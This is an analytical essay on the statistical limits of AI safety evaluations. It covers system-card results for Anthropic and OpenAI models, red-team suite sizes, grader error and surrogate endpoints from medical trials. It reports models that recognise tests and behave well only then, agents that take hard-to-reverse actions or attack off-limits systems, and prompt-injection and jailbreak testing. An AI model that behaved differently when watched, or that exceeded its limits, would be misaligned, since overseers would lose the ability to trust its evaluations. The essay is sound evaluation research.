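The evidence on prompt injection is mixed. Anthropic places Mythos 5 between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on safety tests for coding and computer use. But it also reports that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside prompt injection benchmark.

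The result on safety research supports Simula's case best. Anthropic concluded that, overall, Mythos 5 behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than Mythos Preview. A reader would not guess from this that one kind of misbehaviour had become seven times more likely. How much the increase matters depends on the rates, which Simula's article does not give. A rise from 0.1% to 0.7% would be much less worrying than a rise from 10% to 70%.

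Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and does not treat the problem as unique to Anthropic. It also credits Anthropic with giving more information than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with competitors'.

### What Anthropic claimed for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the model "the strongest-performing model we've tested to date" on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit. This claim concerns one set of tests, so it is narrower than saying that Opus 5.5 is Anthropic's safest model.

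In the audit, an AI investigator puts the model into simulated situations, playing the user and making up the results of the model's actions. Another AI model then scores the behaviour. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the method, counts about 30 aspects of behaviour, including honesty and safety. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure. This is stronger evidence than a high average, because a model that is better on nearly everything will score higher overall under most weightings.

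The full system card contains less favourable results from other tests:

| What Anthropic tested | Result for Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|
| Automated behavioural audit | Best of any model tested |
| Hard-to-reverse actions and acting outside set limits | Much less likely than in recent models |
| Long conversations about biological weapons | Better than Opus 5 |
| Child safety and mental health | Comparable to Opus 5 |
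| Single harmful requests | Slightly worse than Opus 5, mainly on illegal substances |
| Long conversations about surveillance and influence operations | Worse than Opus 5 |
| Malicious requests to an agent | Refused least often of the models tested |

The improvements that Anthropic emphasises mostly concern what the model does on its own initiative, while the declines concern what it does for users who want to cause harm. A company worried that an agent will delete its files therefore has good reason to prefer Opus 5.5 to Opus 5, but someone worried about criminals using the model has less reason to.

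Opus 5.5 may have done poorly on malicious requests because it is more willing to do security work in general, which would make it refuse fewer requests, both harmless and malicious. Anthropic found that it also helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic ran these agent tests without the additional safeguards it uses in its products, so they do not measure how often a malicious user would succeed in practice.

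### Better behaviour and greater risk

A model can also do better on every behavioural test and still carry more risk. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives three reasons why Anthropic's best-aligned model at the time also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. A more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. It also tends to use complicated methods that people find harder to check, and people have a natural incentive to supervise it less.

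Less supervision can offset an improvement in an agent's behavior. Suppose a new agent is half as likely as the old one to commit a serious violation at each step. Because it is more reliable, its users let it take ten times as many steps before they check its work, so it commits five times as many violations between checks, on average. Users also miss more of the violations because the agent's work is more complicated.

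| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a violation at each step | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Steps between checks | 20 | 200 |
| Chance of at least one violation before a check | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| Share of violations that the check misses | 10% | 40% |
| Chance that at least one goes unnoticed | 0.2% | 3.9% |

The new agent is half as likely to commit a violation at any given step. But if violations occur independently, it is about 20 times as likely overall to commit a serious one that nobody notices. Its greater skill could also make each of these unnoticed violations more harmful.

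A more skilled model can also have a higher measured rate of misbehaviour without trying to misbehave more often. The UK AI Security Institute's figures for Astra and Sol count only completed attacks. If both models had attempted an attack in 30% of runs, with Sol succeeding about a fifth of the time and Astra nearly always, the results would have been close to the institute's actual figures of 6.3% for Sol and 29.2% for Astra. Astra's reasoning shows that it was sometimes willing to break the rules, but we can't tell from the two percentages alone whether it was more willing than Sol.

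One objection is that people, not the model, create much of the extra risk by giving it more freedom. If they used the new agent with the old permissions and checks, they would be safer than before. Comparing the models under the same conditions is right for a user who will keep the task and the supervision the same, but not for a developer who is deciding whether to release a model and expects customers to give it more freedom.

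Anthropic's risk reports take these wider conditions into account. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and said it would have to make faster progress on reducing risks to keep them low. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its estimate of the risk from misalignment on eight claims. Some concern how the company's models behave, while others concern whether models could have strong hidden abilities, whether monitoring and other barriers would stop them, and whether the company has considered the right threats.

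Anthropic also argues in the report that a catastrophe is more likely to come from use of its models inside the company than from customers' use. A model can therefore add to the risk before it is released, or even if it never is. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the August report covers an internal model called Model 2, which appears to be more powerful than Mythos and which Anthropic has no plans to release.

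In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic explained in its next system card that it had become less certain after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. The rating can therefore worsen because the company has learned more about the dangers, even if its newest model behaves better than the last. In June, Anthropic had corrected the summary of the Mythos 5 card to rate that model's alignment risk as "very low". Opus 5.5 has the best audit scores of any model Anthropic has tested, but the company rates the risk as "low".

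## How much a clean test can show about rare harms

Some of the best results in a system card come from tests that found no failures. In OpenAI's tests, for example, GPT-6 Astra never attacked the off-limits part of the system and never tried to get around a block that a second model had imposed. A clean result like this is good evidence that a model doesn't fail often, but weak evidence about rare failures.

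Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1 in 100 prompts of some kind. It has a 99% chance of answering one such prompt safely, and a 0.99^520, or 0.5%, chance of answering 520 of them safely. If it fails on 1 prompt in 1,000, the chance of 520 safe answers is 59%, and at 1 in 10,000 it is 95%.

By the same reasoning, after n prompts without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 520 prompts, the limit is 0.57%, or 1 in 174. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the rule to software and concludes that showing a failure rate below one in a billion by testing alone would take about three billion clean runs.

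### Kaur's formula

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind about whether a model is safe. The calculation uses a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is unsafe divided by its probability if the model is safe. This is the inverse of the ratio given earlier for checkpoints, so a smaller number is stronger evidence of safety. Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the updated odds.

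Kaur compares a model that has a harm rate of p with a safer one that has half that rate, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The formula takes three steps:

1. The unsafe model gets through one prompt with probability 1 − p, and through n independent prompts with probability (1 − p)^n.
2. The safer model gets through n prompts with probability (1 − p/2)^n.
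3. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If p is 1 in 100, a clean result has a ratio of (0.990/0.995)^520, or 0.07. If p is 1 in 1,000, the ratio is (0.9990/0.9995)^520, or 0.77. Someone who initially put the chance that the model was unsafe at 50% should lower it to 7% in the first case, but only to 44% in the second.

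When p is small, the ratio is close to e^(−np/2), so a harm that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many prompts:

| Harm rate of the unsafe model | Prompts to change the odds twofold | Tenfold | A hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

A developer should require stronger evidence of safety when releasing an unsafe model would do more harm. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the model is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe, the evidence should raise the odds that it is safe a hundredfold, to 100 to 1.

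Kaur defines a test's evidential ceiling as the most that a single result can change the odds within a given budget. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean result changes the odds by less than a factor of two if the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would still include 1,400 harmful ones. Rescoring or averaging the same answers cannot raise the ceiling. Kaur argues that for harms this rare, developers should stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

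A clean test would still fall well short for rare harms if the safer model never failed at all, instead of failing half as often as the other model. That difference would be easier to detect. The ratio for 520 prompts at 1 in 1,000 would be 0.59 instead of 0.77, and the numbers in the table would fall by about half, but the shortfall for rare harms is a factor of ten or more.

When a harm is common, a test can support the developer's claim even if the model fails once. If p is 1 in 100, one failure in 520 prompts is evidence for the safer model, because the unsafe one would fail about five times on average. The same result is evidence against the safer model if p is 1 in 1,000, with a ratio of 1.54.

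### Kaur's audit of eight test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. If a model's harm rate is 1 in 100, a test needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of a clean result below 5%, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, a test needs 2,995 prompts, more than any of the suites has. A model with that lower rate would have a 59% chance of a clean result on AdvBench and a 73% chance on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts.

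Kaur calls this chance the false-certification probability. Readers can easily mistake it for the chance that a model with a clean result is unsafe, which also depends on how likely the model was to be unsafe before the test.

The suites are worse at comparing models. None has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Their chances range from 15% for XSTest to 59% for SafetyBench, with HarmBench at 19% and AdvBench at 23%. If the old model's rate is 8%, half of the suites are large enough to detect a fall to 4%.

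Kaur calculated the audit's results from the size of each suite and an assumed harm rate, without running any models on the suites. The audit also treats different kinds of tests the same way, although XSTest measures whether models refuse harmless requests and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

### Detecting a difference between two models

Comparing two models takes more data because chance affects the results of both. The power of a comparison is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of prompts needed, which in its simplest form is:

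n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (old model's variance + new model's variance) ÷ difference²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that if the two models were equally safe, the test would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%. Suppose a new model reduces a harm from 1 in 10,000 conversations to 1 in 20,000:

1. An event with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is almost exactly p when p is small. The two variances are therefore about 0.0001 and 0.00005, and their sum is 0.00015.
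2. The difference between the rates is 0.00005, and its square is 0.0000000025.
3. Dividing 0.00015 by 0.0000000025 gives 60,000.
4. Multiplying 60,000 by 2.8², or 7.84, gives about 470,000.

To detect a fall in the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, a developer would need about 470,000 independent conversations with each model. The old model would fail about 47 times and the new one about 23 times. To detect a fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, 4,670 prompts per model would be enough.

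OpenAI's Codex simulation is large enough to detect the difference between Sol's 73 serious flags and Astra's 34. If the tasks are independent, that gap of 39 has a standard error of about 10, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. But the simulation would be far too small to show that a harm had fallen from 1 in 10,000 tasks to 1 in 20,000, because its 54,218 tasks would produce only about five failures for one model and three for the other.

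OpenAI gave both models the same tasks, which can reduce the number needed. Miller recommends this because some of the chance variation cancels out when two models tend to do badly on the same prompts. In the best case, the new model fails only on prompts where the old one also fails, and the number of conversations needed falls from 470,000 to about 157,000. If the two models' failures are unrelated, using the same prompts hardly reduces the number at all.

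### Prompts that repeat one another

These figures all assume that each prompt is a separate piece of evidence. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that more than 45% of the AdvBench prompts are near-identical to others in the set. By a looser standard of similarity, only about 11% are unique, compared with nearly 94% of a same-sized sample from GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. A model that refuses one request for bomb-making instructions will probably refuse the same request in slightly different words, so the second refusal adds little evidence.

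Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a group of similar ones, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, and 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones.

The simple calculation understates the margin of error by different amounts on different tests. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, checked for duplicates and found that 200 questions amounted to 162 distinct ones, which makes the true margin of error only about 11% wider than the simple one. On one reading-comprehension test, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one.

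Repeated answers to one prompt cause a similar problem. In 2023, Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model had given a response worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. As Kaur points out, Anthropic had sampled five answers per prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were bad, so a reader can't work out how often a user would get a bad answer. Even so, this was the only harm rate reported with both an exact count of failures and an exact total in the nine public documents from AI developers that Kaur reviewed.

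### Errors by the grader

A clean result may mean only that the grader missed the failures. If the grader catches half of the harmful answers, a true rate of 1 in 1,000 looks like 1 in 2,000, so the developer needs twice as many prompts to get the same evidence.

Sometimes a grader records a failure that the final score leaves out. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a food-ordering agent whose automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch. Human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in those conversations. In another set of 220 conversations, the grader had noted a suspected bug in 125, and the check still passed all 125. The check could fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule, and it ignored the grader's notes. This is one small company's product, but a reader who saw only "0 of 100" failures could not have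 spotted the fault in the check.

False alarms cause more trouble when harms are rare. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest, an image-sharing site, estimates how often its users see content that breaks its rules. They give this relation:

measured rate = share of violations caught × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

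False alarms can outnumber the real cases, as in the earlier example of messages about psychosis, and they also distort comparisons between models. If a grader catches every harmful answer but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones, the earlier fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 is measured as a fall from 11 to 10.5 per 10,000. The halving then looks like a 5% improvement, and the number of conversations needed to detect it rises from 470,000 to almost 7 million per model.

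Human reviewers can remove most false alarms by checking the flagged answers, about 1,100 per million in this example. Finding the missed failures takes much more work, because they are among the 999,000 answers that the grader passed.

A developer can also measure and correct for the grader's errors using a sample that people have labelled. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides a method that allows for the uncertainty in those measurements, and illustrates it with 100 human labels and a permitted failure rate of 25%. Rare harms would require a much larger human sample. By the rule of three, a grader that raises no false alarms on 100 harmless answers could still have a false-alarm rate of 3%, which is 300 times a harm rate of 1 in 10,000.

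The measured rate of harmful answers also depends on the grader's instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that the rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across 12 differently worded sets of instructions. A grader may also make more mistakes on one model than on another, which can make the less safe model look safer.

### Models that behave differently outside the test

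Adding prompts to a test doesn't help if the model recognises that it is being tested, as some models measurably do, and behaves well throughout. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an unsafe model would behave this way. An unsafe model then has at least a 10% chance of a clean result, whether the test has 500 prompts or 5 million. Even if a safe model would certainly pass, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe is at least 0.1, so a clean result can reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by at most a factor of ten.

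The test prompts may also differ from what users write. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Some difference is expected, since the queries came from ordinary use and the tests are meant to resemble attacks. But a clean result limits the harm rate only for prompts like those in the test, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the test prompts with.

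An agent may also get many more attempts in use than it had in the test. To find out whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, testers often divide the task into stages and start the agent at each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that failed all ten of its attempts at each stage of a four-stage task. They ask how many attempts the agent could make in use while the test still showed, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent's chance of completing the task was at most 1%.

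If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the answer is at least 169 attempts, counting each try at a single stage. If the agent keeps its progress, the answer is 10. The clean result is compatible with a success rate of about 9% per stage. At that rate, four successes in a row are very unlikely, but four successes in a dozen attempts are not. Both figures assume that the agent is no better at any stage in use than in the test, which the test cannot show.

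### Why a sharper test is worth more than a larger one

A harm can be rare because the model seldom fails or because the situation seldom arises. Suppose that 1 conversation in 1,000 concerns suicide and that the model handles 1 in 100 of those badly. Then 1 conversation in 100,000 goes wrong. To get a tenfold change in the odds, a developer would need hundreds of thousands of randomly sampled conversations but only 458 about suicide, provided those 458 were independent and realistic. Targeted tests are therefore much more useful than random ones, but they don't help when the model rarely fails even in the situation being tested.

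Kaur generalises the formula to cover any method of testing, including a red-team campaign in which the attacker adapts to the model's replies. Let q₁ be the probability that the method gets a harmful answer from an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it gets one from a safe model. If n independent attempts all fail, the likelihood ratio is:

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

These examples use Kaur's illustrative values:

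| Method | q₁ | q₀ | Likelihood ratio if every attempt fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.77 |
| One campaign that separates the models well | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Five campaigns that separate them poorly | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Any number of campaigns that succeed equally against both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |

One sharp campaign gives slightly more evidence than five blunt ones, and about as much as 4,400 fixed prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. All three kinds of campaign succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model. The attack success rate, the share of attacks that produce a harmful answer, therefore does not show by itself how much a failed attack proves. A reader also needs to know how often the method succeeds against an acceptably safe model.

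The attack success rate also depends on how testers count attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study that reported 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack got 392 attempts per request and needed only one to succeed, while the older attack got a single attempt. With 392 attempts, even a method that works on 1% of attempts will succeed at least once on 98% of requests.

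A developer can measure q₁ by running the method on a model it knows to be unsafe, called a positive control. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their methods succeed against them. Measuring q₀ is harder, because someone must first establish that a model is acceptably safe. The developer must also count each campaign as one attempt, even if the attacker sends 100 messages that each build on the last reply.

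Testers can also measure a rare failure more precisely by making it more common and then correcting for the increase. Most tests sample only one or a few answers to each prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models. When asked once, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them and Qwen to 64%.

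Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive, so the researchers altered each model's internal activity to create a version that misbehaves more often. They sampled from the altered version and weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it:

weight = probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model

If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 1 time in 10 and the original gives it 1 time in 10,000, each occurrence counts as one thousandth of a failure. With this method, called importance sampling, Angell and colleagues could estimate harm rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. At that rate, 500 ordinary answers would contain no failure 95% of the time. The method still depends on the grader and the choice of prompts. It also requires access to the model's internals, so for most commercial models only the developer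 could use it.

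## When a short-term measure can stand in for a later outcome

Better sampling can measure a model's misbehaviour rate more precisely, but it can't show whether fewer bad answers mean less harm. Medical researchers have the same problem when they test a drug on a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure, because counting deaths would take years. Several surrogates have badly misled researchers, and statisticians have worked out the conditions a short-term measure must meet before it can replace the later outcome.

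### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that the risk of cardiac death is almost four times as high in people with these beats. The drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppressed the beats well. The US Food and Drug Administration approved them for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias, although nobody had tested whether they prevented deaths. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them.

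The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, tested this. It enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra beats an hour. Doctors first checked that one of the drugs suppressed a patient's extra beats. Only patients who responded were then randomly assigned to that drug or a placebo. The trial therefore compared only patients in whom a drug could improve the surrogate, the rate of extra beats.

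In April 1989 the trial's safety board looked at the interim data, and the trial stopped giving patients encainide and flecainide. NEJM Journal Watch gives the final totals for those two drugs, after an average of ten months:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
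| Other deaths | 3 | 5 |

That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, rose the most. Later results from the trial showed that moricizine also raised the risk of death.

The CAST result applies to the kind of patient in the trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors then extended it to people with quite different heart conditions, for whom CAST had no data. Outcome trials, too, can mislead if people apply them to groups they did not study.

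### How a better score can accompany a worse outcome

Statisticians call what happened in CAST the surrogate paradox. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) defines it as a case where a treatment looks beneficial on the surrogate but harms people on the outcome that matters. This is worse than a surrogate failing to predict a benefit, as happened with the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which reduced plaque in the brain but did nothing for patients. Surrogates also succeed. The diabetes drug Jardiance won approval for its effect on blood glucose, and two years later it proved to reduce cardiovascular deaths.

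The paradox can arise because the treatment has other effects that the surrogate doesn't measure. Fleming and DeMets consider such unintended effects the most important reason for failure, though the mechanism in CAST remained unknown. In 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments that they cite, cholesterol fell by 10% on average and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and overall mortality by 1%. A later trial of one drug, simvastatin, reduced cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. Cholesterol was therefore a better guide to the effect of simvastatin than to that of the earlier treatments as a group.

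A chatbot could have unintended effects too. Suppose a developer trains a model to break off any conversation that mentions self-harm. The model will give fewer harmful answers, so its test score will improve. But if people in distress then stop telling anyone how they feel, some of them may be worse off.

Fleming and DeMets describe other ways a surrogate can fail. It may be a symptom of the disease rather than a cause, so that changing it achieves nothing. Or the disease may harm people in several ways, and the treatment may affect only one of them. These faults alone would make a treatment useless but not dangerous. A surrogate can also miss a real benefit if the treatment works in a way that leaves the surrogate unchanged.

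A hidden common cause can also produce the paradox. People who like a product use it a lot in the first month and are still using it a year later, so early use predicts retention. But a change that pushes people to use the product more doesn't necessarily make them like it more, and it may annoy them. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how short-term engagement could then rise overall while long-term retention falls.

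Averaging can produce the paradox even without side effects or hidden causes. Suppose that a better answer helps every user, but that it matters far more in a crisis, and that a new model improves on the common, mild cases and gets worse on the rare, severe ones:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers in 950 conversations about low mood | 190 | 95 |
| Bad answers in 50 conversations about a crisis | 5 | 15 |
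| All bad answers | 195 | 110 |
| Total harm, if a bad answer does 1 unit of harm in low mood and 100 in a crisis | 690 | 1,595 |

The share of bad answers falls by 44% while the harm more than doubles.

### What a surrogate has to capture

In 1989, the year the safety board acted, Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measure is a surrogate if a valid test of whether the treatment affects the measure is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, list the conditions that researchers use to check this:

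1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the outcome.
4. Once we know the surrogate, knowing the treatment adds nothing to our prediction of the outcome.

If T is the outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment, the fourth condition is:

f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S)

Two patients with the same surrogate value should have the same chance of the later outcome, whichever treatment they had. This condition did not hold in CAST. Patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed died more often than the rest, so the number of extra beats did not capture everything the drugs did.

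Most claims for a surrogate rest only on the third condition, that the measure correlates with the later outcome, because it is easy to check. Fleming and DeMets object that "a correlate does not a surrogate make." Extra heartbeats predicted death, for example, but some drugs that suppressed them increased deaths.

Prentice also pointed out that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may be an adequate surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare two drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. Whether people smoke could be a fair measure of an educational campaign against lung cancer, but not of a pill meant to prevent the disease. By the same logic, a set of jailbreak prompts might rank two versions of a refusal filter correctly and still be useless for comparing two models that differ in what they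 can do once someone gets past the filter.

The conditions are awkward to apply. The second requires good evidence that the treatment affects the outcome, and anyone who has that no longer needs a surrogate. The fourth requires researchers to show that there is no remaining difference, and a small trial can easily miss one that exists. Statisticians tried to get around this by calculating the proportion of the treatment's effect that the surrogate explains, but the calculated figure can exceed 100%. Buyse and colleagues found that it was 134% in two large ovarian cancer trials.

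Fleming and DeMets recommended using surrogates to decide whether a new treatment deserves a large trial. They wanted the large trial itself to measure the true outcome, except in the rare cases where the surrogate had already been rigorously validated. A release test fits the first use well because it can show a developer that a candidate model is not worth pursuing. A public claim that the model is safer corresponds to the large trial, so it should rest on the true outcome unless the test has been rigorously validated.

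### Comparing effects across many trials

A single trial can show whether patients with better surrogate values live longer. It can't show whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve survival more, because it contains only one treatment effect of each kind. Buyse and colleagues therefore proposed to use many trials and treat each one as a single data point:

1. In each trial, measure the treatment's effect on the surrogate.
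2. In the same trial, measure its effect on the outcome.
3. Plot the pairs of effects and see how well the first predicts the second.

The fit is an R-squared, which runs from 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (perfect prediction). In its simpler form it is:

R² = (covariance of the two effects)² ÷ (variance of the surrogate effects × variance of the outcome effects)

If the trial-level R-squared is close to 1, the surrogate has trial-level surrogacy, meaning that across many interventions, the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome. Buyse and colleagues also calculated a patient-level R-squared and wanted both to be high.

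Their two examples gave very different results. For advanced ovarian cancer, they had four trials with 1,194 patients and split the two larger trials by hospital to get 50 data points. A treatment's effect on the time until the cancer progressed predicted its effect on survival with an R-squared of about 0.94, so they accepted time to progression as a surrogate. Using it saved little time, however, because most patients died within a year of progression.

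The second example was macular degeneration, an eye disease. The surrogate was the change in a patient's eyesight after six months, and the outcome was the change after a year. The trial-level R-squared across 36 centres was 0.69, which Buyse and colleagues judged too low, even though both were the same measurement on the same patients. A developer that uses a score from release week to predict harm over several years has a much harder task, because the gap is longer and the score measures something different from the harm.

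Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed a number that would help a doctor interpret a new result more than an R-squared of 0.69 does. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate that would let researchers predict some effect on the outcome. If the threshold for a blood pressure drug were 8 points, researchers couldn't predict an effect on the outcome from a drug that lowered pressure by 5, even if the 5-point drop were statistically beyond doubt.

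Both methods require several earlier trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. When there is only one, Hsiao and colleagues suggest taking the relationship between surrogate and outcome from that trial, distorting it in many plausible ways, and applying each distorted version to the surrogate values from the new trial. If small distortions turn the predicted benefit into harm, the new result is fragile. But someone has to judge which distortions are plausible, and the data from the new trial can't be used to decide this.

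### Combining several early measures

Economists who study schools or job training also have to wait a long time for outcomes. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to combine several early measures instead of looking for one perfect surrogate. The index is the long-term outcome predicted from those measures. Researchers learn how to make this prediction from an older dataset that contains both the early measures and the final outcome. They then calculate the index for everyone in a new experiment and compare its average in the treated and control groups.

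*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind the method:

- **Unconfoundedness.** Within the experiment, the treated and untreated groups do not differ in ways that affect the results, once researchers allow for known characteristics. Random assignment achieves this.
- **Surrogacy.** The treatment affects the outcome only through the early measures. This is Prentice's fourth condition, applied to the whole set of measures.
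- **Comparability.** The early measures predict the outcome equally well in the old data and in the new experiment.

Adding more early measures makes surrogacy more plausible, because fewer of the treatment's effects can bypass them all. It doesn't help with comparability.

The method has worked in some cases where researchers could check it. For a job-training programme in California, Athey and colleagues showed that employment in the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the effect over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports an experiment in which the outcome was revenue over 18 months. The researchers used an index based on how early data related to that outcome. From the second month on, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on the actual 18-month revenue. But choosing whom to target by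 short-term revenue alone did not detectably beat the existing policy.

An AI developer would struggle most with comparability. It would need records of what happened to users of earlier models, and it would have to assume that the same early signs predict the same later outcomes with the new model. If people confide more in a better chatbot, for example, a long conversation about loneliness may no longer predict what it used to.

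A more accurate predictor does not remove the need for these assumptions either. Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, consider using an AI model's predictions as the surrogate, such as its estimate of heart failure risk from an electrical recording of the heart. A model that predicts heart failure very well in untreated patients will still get a drug's effect wrong if the drug affects the heart in a way that the recording doesn't show. Researchers cannot test for this without outcomes for treated patients, but they can correct the estimate if they observe the true outcome for a small number of patients.

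### Deciding on a release from tests alone

Schultzberg (2026), who works at Spotify, applies the trial-level approach to AI products in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* The paper is about teams that have changed their AI system, perhaps by rewriting a prompt or swapping the model, and improved its score on an offline test. The team must then decide whether to release the change straight away or run an A/B test with real users first.

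The paper separates four things that people may mean when they call a test valid:

| Level | What it establishes | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single outputs | The grader labels answers as people would | Agreement between grader and humans |
| Whole systems | The test ranks different models as people would | Benchmark scores compared with human preferences |
| Users within one experiment | The test score captures the change's whole effect on each user | Score and outcome measured for the same users |
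| Interventions | Changes that raise the score also improve the outcome | Pairs of effects from many past changes |

The team can answer its question only with evidence from the last level. Even if a grader agrees with human reviewers on every answer, its score can be a poor guide to the later outcome, because both judge only the text. For example, they may agree that a customer support agent's reply solves the problem correctly, while the customer finds it confusing and writes again two days later.

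A score can pass Prentice's fourth condition and still fail at the last level. Schultzberg proves this with a constructed example in which every change raises the score by 1 or 2 points, and within each experiment the score accounts for the change's whole effect on users. But a higher score leads to a better outcome in half of the experiments and a worse one in the other half, so a team that sees a 2-point gain cannot tell whether its users will benefit. Schultzberg also constructs the opposite case, in which the condition fails in every experiment but the gain in score predicts the gain in outcome exactly.

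The decision rule needs a limit on acceptable risk, such as 10%:

- Ship the change if the chance that it fails to improve the outcome is at most 10%.
- Kill it if the chance that it would improve the outcome is at most 10%.
- Otherwise, run an A/B test.

Schultzberg works through the rule for an imaginary support agent. The outcome is the share of requests that the agent resolves without a human taking over or the customer coming back within seven days. Past changes raised the test score by 0.5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and raised the outcome by 0.05 points, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The true R-squared between the two effects is 0.6, and the test measures each gain with a standard error of 1 point. If the effects follow a bell curve, the prediction is:

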